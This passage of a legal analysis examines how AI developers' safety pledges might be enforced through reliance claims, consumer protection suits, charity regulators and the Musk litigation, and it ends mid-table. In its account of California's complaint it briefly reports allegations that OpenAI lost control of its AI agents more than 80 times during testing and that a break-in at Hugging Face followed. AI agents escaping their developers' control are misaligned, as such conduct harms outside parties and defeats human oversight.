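A researcher who joined a company for a promised share of its computing power would probably have the strongest claim. The company wanted her to rely on the promise, and she changed jobs because of it, so reliance would be the strongest part of her case. The promise itself would be the weak point if she relied only on a public announcement as loosely worded as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge. A written message from an executive telling her that her team would get a stated amount each year would largely solve this problem.

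A court would be unlikely to order the company to provide the computing power, and would more likely compensate her for what she gave up. Suppose she left a job paying $300,000 a year for one paying $250,000, spent $20,000 on moving, and resigned after two years without the promised resources. Her loss would be $50,000 × 2 + $20,000 = $120,000. If the new job had paid more than the old one, she might have no financial loss.

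Actual reliance may be the strongest element of a claim by a business that chose a model because of its developer's safety policy. Its purchasing records might show that it compared several developers' policies and paid more for this developer's model. But the claim would probably still fail, because the promise was part of a general policy and a business that cared so much about it could have asked for it in the contract. If the developer had confirmed in writing that it would keep a particular safeguard for that customer, a court might award the cost of switching to another supplier. Whether the policy misled customers is a separate matter for consumer protection law.

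A rival that slowed down in response to another developer's pledge might have lost a lot, and that loss would be the strongest part of its case. But a developer that pledges to pause in certain circumstances hasn't promised its rivals anything about what will happen if they pause too. The rival would also have trouble showing that it acted reasonably, because its lawyers would have known that the other developer could revise the pledge. If that happened, the rival could have returned to full speed immediately. Finally, it would need evidence that it slowed down because of the pledge and not for another reason, such as a shortage of chips.

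If the rival overcame all this, a court might award it the cost of keeping staff and computers idle until the rival learned that the pledge had changed. Lost profits would be much harder to prove. A direct offer such as "we will pause if you do" would support a stronger claim, but it would look like a contract and could raise antitrust concerns.

The last claimant is a bystander injured after a developer releases a model without promised safeguards and criminals use it to shut down a hospital's computers. The injustice is clear, but the bystander had never heard of the pledge and so did not rely on it. Section 90 protects a "third person" who relies on a promise, but not one who is only harmed when a company breaks it. Market reliance theory probably wouldn't help either, because it protects participants in a market. A court applying promissory estoppel would therefore award the bystander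 nothing.

The bystander might do better with a negligence claim. Under a rule that Barnes also tried to use, someone who takes on a task they should recognize as necessary to protect another person can be liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk. This version of the rule doesn't require reliance. The developer could reply that failing to add a promised safeguard left the bystander no worse off than if it had never promised one.

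### Whether "we may update this policy" defeats reliance

A sentence such as "we may update this policy" makes it riskier to rely on a safety framework, but it protects the company less than a statement that it isn't promising anything. A warning that a promise may change implies that the promise applies until it does. The Ninth Circuit wrote that Yahoo could easily avoid liability if it would "disclaim any intention to be bound". Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap comes close to such a disclaimer.

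Suppose a developer announces in January that it will monitor all internal use of its best model, but that it may update this policy. If it quietly stops monitoring in March without updating the policy, the warning is no defense. If it instead publishes a weaker policy in March, someone who joins the company in April can't reasonably rely on the old one.

The difficult case is an engineer who turned down another job in February because of the original policy. She knew the policy could change, so she could not reasonably expect monitoring to continue forever. She could still argue that she expected the developer to change the policy honestly and with some warning. California's highest court required reasonable notice when Pacific Bell ended its job security policy. That was a contract case, but a judge might use the same idea to decide how much reliance was reasonable.

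Other statements made to the person relying on the pledge would matter too. In Ypsilanti, repeated warnings at the hearing counted against the township. An engineer whose recruiter had described the policy as binding could argue that the recruiter's statement supports her claim. Some of the people whom Anthropic's staff reassured about its old policy could make a similar argument. A company might answer that recruiters have no authority to make such promises. The trial judge in the steel case accepted a similar defense, but the Ninth Circuit raised no such objection to an assurance from Yahoo's director of communications.

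Claimants may also have trouble proving what a policy said when they relied on it. Contreras describes how, in 2011, Hitachi pledged a patent to a scheme whose rules made pledges irrevocable. By mid-2012 the scheme no longer listed Hitachi as a member or the patent as pledged, and outsiders could not find out which patent Hitachi had pledged. Anyone basing a major decision on a safety framework would be wise to save a dated copy and ask the company to confirm in writing how long that version will apply to them.

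## Is breaking a safety pledge deceptive under consumer protection law?

A government lawyer who brings a consumer protection case doesn't have to prove that there was a contract or that anyone relied on the company's promise. The lawyer mainly has to show that the company's statements were likely to mislead its customers. These cases therefore avoid most of the obstacles to a contract or promissory estoppel claim. Several American states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws in 2026.

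Breaking a safety pledge can be deceptive if the company keeps telling customers that it follows the pledge. Openly dropping a pledge usually isn't deceptive. The law works much better for claims about a product people already use, such as ChatGPT, than for promises about how a developer will handle its future models.

### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explained what it means by "deceptive" in a policy statement in October 1983, and many states use a similar test. The test has three parts:

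- *A misleading representation, omission or practice.* The claim can be express or implied. The FTC looks at the overall impression, so a true sentence can mislead if the company leaves out something important.
- *A reasonable consumer.* The FTC considers how a consumer acting reasonably would understand the claim. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as doctors, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
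- *Materiality.* The claim must be likely to affect people's decisions about the product. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and usually treats claims about health or safety as material too.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone, or that any customer lost money.

Under the policy statement, if reasonable consumers could understand a claim in more than one way and one of those meanings is false, the company is responsible for the false one. The trial judge in the steel mills case took nearly the opposite approach, requiring only that the company's own definition of "profit" be reasonable.

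In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, the same rule would require the FTC to show only that customers could reasonably read OpenAI's table as the Midas Project did, not that this was the better reading. OpenAI would still have a decent defense. The readers of such a table are mostly specialists, and OpenAI published its own reading when it released the model, so the overall impression was less misleading than the table alone.

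### False statements, insincere promises and changed minds

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot to hospitals and writes on its website, "We monitor all internal use of our models." If it was doing no monitoring at the time, the statement was false when made. This is the easiest case for a regulator, who can compare the statement with what the company was doing that day.

Suppose the developer instead writes in January, "We will monitor all internal use from June," although its leaders have already decided not to. The company has misrepresented its intentions, even though the monitoring is not yet due. The law has long treated an intention as a fact that someone can lie about. In *Edgington v. Fitzmaurice* (1885), the English judge Lord Justice Bowen wrote that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion". An intention is harder to prove, though, and a regulator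 would probably need internal messages or a budget with no money for monitoring.

Finally, suppose the developer sincerely planned to start monitoring but changed its mind in May. The January promise was not deceptive when the developer made it. If the developer announces the change and corrects its website, new customers know what they are getting. If it leaves the promise up after June, hospitals will reasonably believe that the monitoring is happening, and the developer will be misleading them about its current practice.

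Anthropic's promise to pause is closest to this last example, because the company announced in February 2026 that it was dropping the promise. A deception claim would have to concern the period before that announcement. A regulator would need evidence that Anthropic had already decided to drop the promise while still using it to win customers. No such evidence is public, and the early discussion of the change among employees wouldn't be enough.

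### How the FTC made privacy policies enforceable

In the late 1990s, no general federal law required American websites to have a privacy policy, so a company that published one was making a voluntary commitment, much as AI developers do now. The FTC began treating these policies as representations to consumers, and charging companies with deception when they didn't follow their own policies.

The FTC's first internet privacy case, in 1998, was against GeoCities, which hosted people's personal web pages. GeoCities asked new members for optional details such as their income and marital status, and said it wouldn't share them with anyone without permission. The FTC alleged that GeoCities had passed these details to marketers. GeoCities settled without admitting the charges. It paid no fine, but agreed not to misrepresent how it used personal information and to post a clear privacy notice.

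Gateway Learning, which sold the *Hooked on Phonics* reading program, promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2004 the FTC alleged that the company had rented out the information anyway, then rewritten its policy to allow this and applied the new version to people who had signed up under the old one. The FTC called the broken promise deceptive and the retroactive change *unfair*. Unfairness is a separate part of section 5 that covers substantial injuries that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that aren't outweighed by benefits. In a settlement, Gateway Learning agreed to get customers' consent before applying such changes to data it had already collected, and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

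The third case shows how a voluntary promise can eventually lead to a large penalty. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken several privacy promises, including one not to share users' personal information with advertisers. Facebook agreed to a 20-year order that barred further misrepresentations and required outside assessments of its privacy program. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion. The penalty was for violating the order, since the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement.

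*Gateway Learning* is the most useful precedent for pledges that a developer reserves the right to update. If a developer promises not to train its models on customers' conversations, it probably can't start training on conversations it has already collected just by changing the policy. A business that built its software on a model because the developer promised certain safeguards could make a similar argument, but a weaker one because it can switch to another model. This reasoning is harder to apply to a promise to pause development, because customers haven't handed over anything under the old promise that the company then uses under the new one.

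### The White House commitments and the FTC

Four days after the White House announced its AI commitments in July 2023, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argued that the FTC could enforce them in the same way. Senior officials from the seven companies had affirmed the commitments in public, and Microsoft, Google and OpenAI had repeated or explained them on their websites. The article acknowledged that words such as "developing" and "prioritizing" gave the companies "wiggle room". But it argued that at least some commitments, such as testing for listed risks and reporting what models can and can't do, were specific enough to enforce immediately.

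The article also answered the objection that the companies had promised only to follow voluntary principles. The FTC has brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow voluntary programs, including the Safe Harbor program for transferring Europeans' data to the United States and codes of conduct for online advertising. The agency also asks what an ordinary consumer would understand, "not … a contracts lawyer", so careful drafting may not protect a company whose overall message is misleading.

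This is a good argument for the specific commitments, but the comparison has weaknesses. Many of the Safe Harbor cases were about whether a company's certification was current, which anyone could look up, unlike whether a company is giving "priority" to research on societal risks. The article also acknowledged that most of the FTC's privacy cases ended in settlements, so judges have had few chances to decide how far the approach extends. The FTC has not publicly enforced the commitments so far, though the article predicted that it "probably will."

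The FTC's priorities have also changed since 2023, but it still pursues false claims about AI products. In April 2025, it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general text. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes an inquiry the agency opened in September 2025 into how chatbots affect children.

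In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review earlier investigations and orders for legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". That December, the FTC canceled a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake product reviews. With these priorities, the FTC may well act on a false statistic in an advertisement, but it seems less likely to bring a case that would slow a leading developer's research. It does not appear to have charged any developer with breaking its own safety framework. States can act without the FTC under their own consumer protection laws.

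### Which safety claims are puffery

*Puffery* is praise or aspiration so general that the law assumes nobody reasonably relies on it, such as "the best coffee in town". Companies accused of deception often argue that their statements were puffery. The argument would work very differently for these three sentences:

1. "We prioritize safety."
2. "We do not deploy High-capability models until risks are sufficiently minimized."
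3. "We will give safety research 20 percent of our computing power this year."

"We prioritize safety" is probably puffery by itself, because almost every company could say it and it doesn't commit the speaker to any particular spending, test or delay. But if a company put it above a list of tests that it claimed to run on every model, a customer would reasonably read the two together, and the company would risk a deception claim if it had skipped the tests.

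The sentence about High-capability models, which resembles OpenAI's framework, is partly vague and partly factual. A regulator couldn't prove it false just by pointing to remaining risk, because "sufficiently" allows some risk. But the sentence also implies that the company checks which models are High, assesses their risks and holds back a release until someone has honestly judged the safeguards adequate. If the company released a High model without doing any of this, the sentence would be false whatever "sufficiently" means.

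The numerical promise is not puffery, because the company's records would show whether the promise was kept. A number can still leave room for argument, as OpenAI's pledge of computing power did. A precise promise also may not matter to customers. Anthropic's promise to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees is one of the easiest to check, but few people would choose a chatbot because of it.

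Statements of aspiration are a harder case. In *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024), an environmental group argued that Coca-Cola misled shoppers by presenting itself as sustainable while producing enormous amounts of plastic waste. Some of the statements were goals, such as using at least 50 percent recycled material in its packaging by 2030. The trial judge dismissed the case, partly because the statements were aspirational, but the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed. It reasoned that announcing a goal can mislead people if they would think the company is making serious efforts to reach it when it isn't, and that several statements can together create a misleading impression. The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Coca-Cola had deceived anyone.

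This reasoning could apply to pledges that would be unenforceable under contract law. Anthropic describes the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments", and that wording is a strong defense to a contract claim. Under *Earth Island*, the same wording wouldn't necessarily defeat a claim that Anthropic had used the goals to impress customers while making no real effort to meet them. If Anthropic tried hard and failed, there would be no deception.

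### Whether a safety framework is commercial speech

A developer might also argue that its safety framework is a contribution to public debate and not an advertisement. The First Amendment protects *commercial speech*, which broadly means speech that promotes a sale, much less than speech about public issues. The government can ban commercial speech that is false or misleading, but a court is more likely to excuse an honest mistake when a company is discussing public issues.

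The California Supreme Court considered this distinction in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002). In the 1990s critics accused Nike of mistreating workers at the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike replied in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors, saying among other things that the workers received at least the legal wage. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike for false advertising and for violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

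The court ruled four to three that these statements were commercial speech. It looked at the speaker, the audience and the content. Nike sells shoes, it was addressing actual and potential customers, and it was making factual claims about its own operations that would help it sell more shoes. The statements were still commercial speech even though factory conditions were a matter of public importance. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it without deciding the question. Nike settled in 2003 by agreeing to pay $1.5 million to a labor monitoring group, before any court had decided whether its statements were true.

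Under this test, "our monitors review every internal use of the model" could be commercial speech even in a technical report, if the company expects customers to read the report. "Governments should regulate frontier AI" is an opinion about policy and would have full protection. A framework usually contains both kinds of statement, and its readers include customers, regulators and researchers, so a court might have to go through it sentence by sentence. A company's promises to White House officials would be harder to classify than the same promises on its product pages. *Kasky* is only a California decision, and three of the seven judges dissented.

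### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) is about harm to people who used ChatGPT or were attacked by its users. But it also includes a deception claim under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, using almost the same test as the FTC's.

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier's complaint quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The statement about OpenAI's mission sounds like puffery by itself, but the one about teenagers is much more specific, and parents might well rely on it. To show that these statements are material, Uthmeier alleges that safety affects whether people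 subscribe and that OpenAI made the claims to attract subscribers.

In the complaint, OpenAI's voluntary commitments serve mainly as evidence about its conduct. The complaint alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to get ahead of Google and spent one week on safety testing that should have taken months. It contrasts this with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which allegedly required extensive evaluation and outside auditors for high-risk systems. Using the framework as evidence is probably a better strategy than claiming that every departure from it is illegal. A court doesn't have to interpret the whole document to find that a company misled people about its testing when the company wrote down what thorough testing involves and then didn't do it.

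The complaint also revives the dispute over the Superalignment team, alleging that OpenAI gave it only 1 to 2 percent of the company's computing power, much of it on old chips. The complaint describes the pledge as 20 percent of OpenAI's computing power, but the company promised only 20 percent of what it had secured by July 2023. A reasonable consumer might have understood the pledge as the broader promise, and OpenAI could be held responsible for that interpretation. However, Florida doesn't list the pledge among the deceptive representations, and it would have trouble showing that many people chose ChatGPT because of it.

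### The other states

Later that June, a larger group of states began investigating OpenAI, which said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users* reported that New York and California were leading the investigation, which covers whether OpenAI has been open about its products' risks. New York subpoenaed documents on advertising and on the company's internal policies for its models.

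After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 attorneys general, including Iowa's, wrote to Altman on August 3 that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection and data privacy laws, among others. They didn't quote any safety pledge or specify which statements were misleading. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents, including everything about its policies for keeping tests safe, and to protect employees who report problems. They also demanded that OpenAI stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so responsibly. The letter is not a court order, and they asked for more caution than OpenAI had promised in its framework.

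Eight states, six of which signed the letter, sued OpenAI on October 14: Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reported that each state filed in its own courts and that they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, summarizing the central claim: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice". OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

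These suits are mainly about how a chatbot treats its users and whether the product matched its marketing. They could succeed without establishing anything about thresholds, safeguards for internal models or promises to halt.

California's lawsuit comes much closer to those subjects. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in mid-November, concerns the Hugging Face break-in. It alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured customers and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure testing environments. It calls these assurances misleading because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued its experiments despite evidence that the safeguards were inadequate. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents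 more than 80 times during testing.

A company's claim that it tests its models under constant oversight is the sort of statement a deception case needs, because it describes current practices that a court can compare with the company's records. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. It might respond that it described its general approach and never guaranteed that every test was secure, or that a statement in a technical report didn't influence customers. The California Attorney General also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about other incidents, so the court may have to settle what evidence the company must hand over before deciding whether the assurances were false.

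### The nonprofits' lawsuit

On November 12, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco, also under California's Unfair Competition Law. They argue that the companies know they can't control what they are building and should therefore have to stop. Breaking promises is not their main accusation. The opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the companies' warnings, quoting Altman's remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

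According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the nonprofits' complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing artificial general intelligence and systems that improve themselves. These claims don't depend on what any company promised, so if the nonprofits won, they could stop a developer that had kept every pledge. Even if they lost, a developer could still be liable for deceiving its customers.

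Together with the states' suits, this suit puts companies in an awkward position. A developer that calls its products safe may face a claim that it concealed the dangers, while one that describes the dangers may have its words used as evidence that it should stop its research. Describing the dangers seems less risky, because an accurate warning is a strong defense to a deception claim, and the nonprofits would have to persuade a judge to take the unusual step of freezing much of an industry's research.

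### What the plaintiffs want

None of the lawsuits in the table appears to have produced a ruling on whether a company's safety statements were deceptive. In the nonprofits' case, no defendant had filed a response as of November 13, according to Bot Mutiny.

| Lawsuit (2026) | Main law | Remedies sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June | State deceptive practices law, plus negligence, product liability, fraud and public nuisance | An end to misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks; parental consent before collecting data from children under 13; up to $10,000 per willful violation; damages |
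| Eight states, October | Each state's consumer protection law | Changes to ChatGPT and stronger protections for users; penalties and damages; in some cases, limits on self-improving models until OpenAI shows they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits, November | California's Unfair Competition Law | A ban on developing or deploying more capable systems, and on AI systems doing their own research into them |
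| California, November | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law | A court order, measures to end the danger, and civil penalties |

The possible penalties are hard to estimate because they depend on how a court counts violations. Florida allows up to $10,000 per violation, so the maximum would be $50,000 if a judge counted five misleading statements as five violations. If the judge instead counted one violation for each of a million users who saw the statements, the maximum would be $10 billion. The judge could set a much lower penalty in either case.

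### Whether customers care about frontier risks

Materiality may be the biggest obstacle to using consumer protection law for frontier safety pledges. A parent choosing a chatbot probably cares whether it might encourage self-harm, but it is less clear that they care whether OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards for an unreleased model. The FTC usually presumes that safety claims are material, but this presumption makes the most sense for dangers to the buyer. A company could try to rebut it with surveys showing that customers chose products by price and quality and that few had heard of its safety framework.

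Business customers would provide better evidence. A bank or government agency might ask every supplier how it protects its model weights and choose one because of its answer. But these customers are also more likely to read a framework closely, which makes it harder to argue that they misunderstood it.

The people most endangered by a broken pledge may not be customers. The way OpenAI tested its models harmed Hugging Face, regardless of what OpenAI had told ChatGPT subscribers. States can address such harm through unfairness or public nuisance law, as Florida and California are trying to do. Those claims can succeed even if the company promised nothing, so they protect the public without enforcing the pledge.

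### Who can sue

Only the FTC can enforce section 5, so private plaintiffs must rely on state law. Kasky could sue Nike without having bought any shoes because California then let almost anyone sue on the public's behalf. In 2004 the state's voters ended this by requiring private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge.

A ChatGPT subscriber might meet the requirement of having lost money. In *Kwikset Corp. v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court held that people who bought locks falsely labeled "Made in U.S.A." had lost money if they wouldn't have bought them otherwise. A subscriber who paid $20 a month because of a specific safety claim could make the same argument. Someone who used the free version, or who had never read the claim, would have much more trouble.

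The four nonprofits must also show a loss. Their best precedent is probably *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which the same court held that an organization can meet this requirement if it spends staff time responding to a business practice that threatens its mission. Time spent preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. District of Columbia law lets public interest groups such as Earth Island sue on behalf of consumers, so a nonprofit that wanted to challenge a developer's safety claims, rather than its research, might do better there.

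### Whether a court would restore the safeguard

Even a successful case might not produce the promised safeguard. The usual remedy for deception is an order to stop deceiving people. If a court found that OpenAI had exaggerated its monitoring, OpenAI could comply by improving the monitoring or by describing it more modestly. The second option would be cheaper, and other developers might respond to the ruling by making fewer specific claims, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

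Financial remedies are also limited. The Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) that the FTC's main power to seek court orders doesn't let it recover consumers' losses, so a first case over a broken pledge might cost a developer very little. States can seek penalties in a first case, but that money wouldn't go toward securing a model's weights or doing more testing unless a settlement required it.

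A detailed settlement could require more of a developer than its pledge did. The FTC's 2011 settlement with Facebook, for example, required the company to maintain a privacy program and submit to outside assessments for 20 years. A state could similarly require a developer to keep specified monitoring in place, let an outside assessor inspect it, and give notice before weakening it. A court order would impose these duties, so the developer couldn't remove them by publishing a new version of its framework. Facebook later paid a $5 billion penalty for violating its settlement, which shows that such orders can have serious consequences but don't guarantee compliance.

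## Can investors, donors or charity regulators enforce a company's promises?

Donors and investors gave the company money and may be able to prove what it told them at the time. Most other claimants fail because they can't show this. Charity regulators don't need to have given anything, because the law makes them responsible for protecting charitable assets.

Charity regulators have achieved the most so far. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained commitments from OpenAI that limit what its directors may consider when making safety decisions. The best-known donor to sue an AI developer lost because he sued too late. Shareholders can sue over false statements about safety, but they usually have to show that their shares fell because the truth came out.

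### Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in December 2015 and gave it about $38 million between 2016 and 2020. He says he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and make its technology freely available as open source. OpenAI's founding certificate was much vaguer about open source. It stated that the organization would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which leaves most of the decision to OpenAI.

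The clearest exchange about the first condition came in September 2017, when the founders were discussing how to raise more capital. According to the court's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw), Musk emailed the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!", which is not quite a commitment. But Brockman's private notes from that November suggest that he knew how Musk would understand such assurances. He wrote, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie," using "b-corp" to mean a for-profit company with a social purpose. OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary in March 2019.

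Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, alleging breach of contract and promissory estoppel, among other things. He withdrew that case in June and later sued again in federal court, as GZERO Media's *Elon Musk refiles his OpenAI lawsuit* reported. The table shows what happened to his main theories.

| Theory | Result |
|---|---|
| Promissory estoppel | Musk withdrew the state case before a judge ruled on it |
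| Express contract | The federal judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Implied contract, based on the parties' conduct | The judge let it continue, but Musk dropped it in October 2025 when he had to choose between it and unjust enrichment |
| False advertising | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Fraud | The judge let it go to trial, but Musk dropped it in April 2026 |
| Breach of charitable trust | Went to trial; the judge dismissed it as too late |
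| Unjust enrichment, meaning that OpenAI unfairly kept a benefit | Went to trial; the judge dismissed it as too late |

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2025) rejected Musk's express contract claim because he had no single document, and the emails he relied on, from 2015 to 2019, did not amount to a contract stated in words. She dismissed his false advertising claim because he had helped to write the public statement that he said had misled him. But she thought the founders' alleged promises to him were not puffery and were specific enough to support a fraud claim. Musk dropped that claim just before the trial (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*).

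That left the charitable trust as the main issue. If someone gives a charity money for a specific purpose, the gift can create a trust, which requires the charity to use the money for that purpose. A gift for the charity's general purposes doesn't create one. OpenAI argued that Musk had made a general gift, while Musk pointed to his two conditions.

In March 2025 Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial, writing that whether a trust existed "remains a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*). She had strongly indicated that she would be inclined to block the restructuring if a trust did exist (Fortune, 2025). In January 2026 she sent the question to trial, reasoning that a donor's purpose can be specific enough to create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does, as when someone gives money to a research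 hospital for medical research.

Fortune (2026) reported that, after three weeks of testimony, the nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its verdict the same day, May 18, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk had three years to sue over the trust and two years to sue for unjust enrichment, counted from when he knew or should have known what OpenAI had done. He filed the federal case in August 2024, so the cutoffs were August 2021 and August 2022. Altman had sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and had hidden how much it was moving out of the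 nonprofit, so that he learned the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He had asked for hundreds of billions of dollars, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

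### What the case decided about founding promises

The verdict did not establish whether OpenAI made the promises Musk alleged or broke them. The jurors answered only questions about timing, according to the verdict form as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). One of OpenAI's lawyers overstated the result by telling reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts", as quoted in Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

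The judge's earlier rulings are more helpful to future claimants. She accepted that a donor can sue to enforce a charitable trust, that friendly emails and conduct might together amount to an implied contract, and that a broad charitable purpose can be specific enough. But she made these rulings at stages when a judge must accept the claimant's allegations or interpret disputed evidence in the claimant's favor, and they don't bind other courts.

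The time limit for suing is a particular problem for vague promises because it is hard to tell when they have been broken. Donors know the date of the breach if a charity promises to stay a nonprofit and then sells itself. But when a charity promises to put its mission first and slowly becomes more commercial, a donor who sues early may be told there is no breach yet, and one who waits for a clear breach may sue too late. Musk became suspicious in 2017 and sued seven years later.

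### Why attorneys general can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity has no shareholders, and the people it is supposed to help are usually too numerous and too loosely defined to have individual rights. If a cancer research foundation spends its money on yachts, no particular patient can show that the money would have gone to them. The law therefore makes a public official, normally the state attorney general, responsible for protecting the charity's purpose.

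Courts have also worried that charities would face constant lawsuits if anyone could sue. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), the California Supreme Court acknowledged that an attorney general can't pursue every case. It allowed trustees to sue as well, but not the general public, because trustees are few and already responsible for the charity's affairs. In 2005 a California appeals court let a donor sue over a gift to endow a professorship at UCLA, after the university allegedly failed to appoint someone who met the donor's conditions. Musk relied on the same principle. An ordinary ChatGPT user has given OpenAI's nonprofit nothing and has no comparable special interest in it.

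State attorneys general's power to enforce a charity's mission can make a company's safety promises matter legally even without a contract. On September 5, 2025, while reviewing OpenAI's restructuring, Attorneys General Rob Bonta of California and Kathleen Jennings of Delaware wrote to its board about the deaths of young people who had used ChatGPT. According to MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs* (2025), they told the board that deploying AI safely was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce this.

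OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is as vague as any of its pledges. A court would probably not use it to choose between two reasonable testing schedules. The attorneys general had much more influence during the restructuring because OpenAI wanted to avoid their opposition.

### The agreements behind OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI completed the restructuring in late October 2025. Its nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI made 20 commitments in a memorandum of understanding with the California attorney general, and most of them also appear in the Delaware attorney general's statement that she did not object to the restructuring.

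According to Not For Private Gain, the main terms on safety are:

- The corporation's charter requires directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security matters.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the business develops and deploys models. It can require the business to reduce a risk, including by halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board and can observe meetings of the business's board.
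- The Foundation appoints the business's directors and can remove them. It must give the attorneys general 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the mission or reduce these rights.
- The business must publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, and give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

These terms are much stronger than a published safety framework, because OpenAI can't remove them by posting a new version. Some are still vague, and OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". Releasing a model with known weaknesses surely counts, but spending less on monitoring to pay for more training might not.

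Bonta is the obvious person to enforce the California memorandum, since OpenAI made its commitments to his office. He could ask a court to order OpenAI to comply, or rely on his general authority over charitable assets. The Delaware document is a statement of non-objection, so Jennings would probably rely more on her authority over charities and the commitments OpenAI made to obtain the statement. Both offices are entitled to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. The public is not a party to either document, and a user who claimed to be a third-party beneficiary would face the same difficulty as the Los Angeles residents in *Martinez*, who could not enforce government contracts meant to help them.

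The Foundation can act without going to court, by withholding approval or replacing directors, but this depends on its independence from the business. Before the restructuring, Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged the two officials to reject the plan, warning that the business would answer to the nonprofit "and almost no one else". The group regarded the nonprofit as a rubber stamp. At the time of the September 2026 review, all but one of the Foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business they were supposed to supervise.

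### Whether OpenAI has kept the agreements

In that review, Not For Private Gain assessed OpenAI's compliance with each of the 20 commitments. The group considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, so it is hardly neutral, but its ratings were fairly restrained:

| Rating | Number of commitments |
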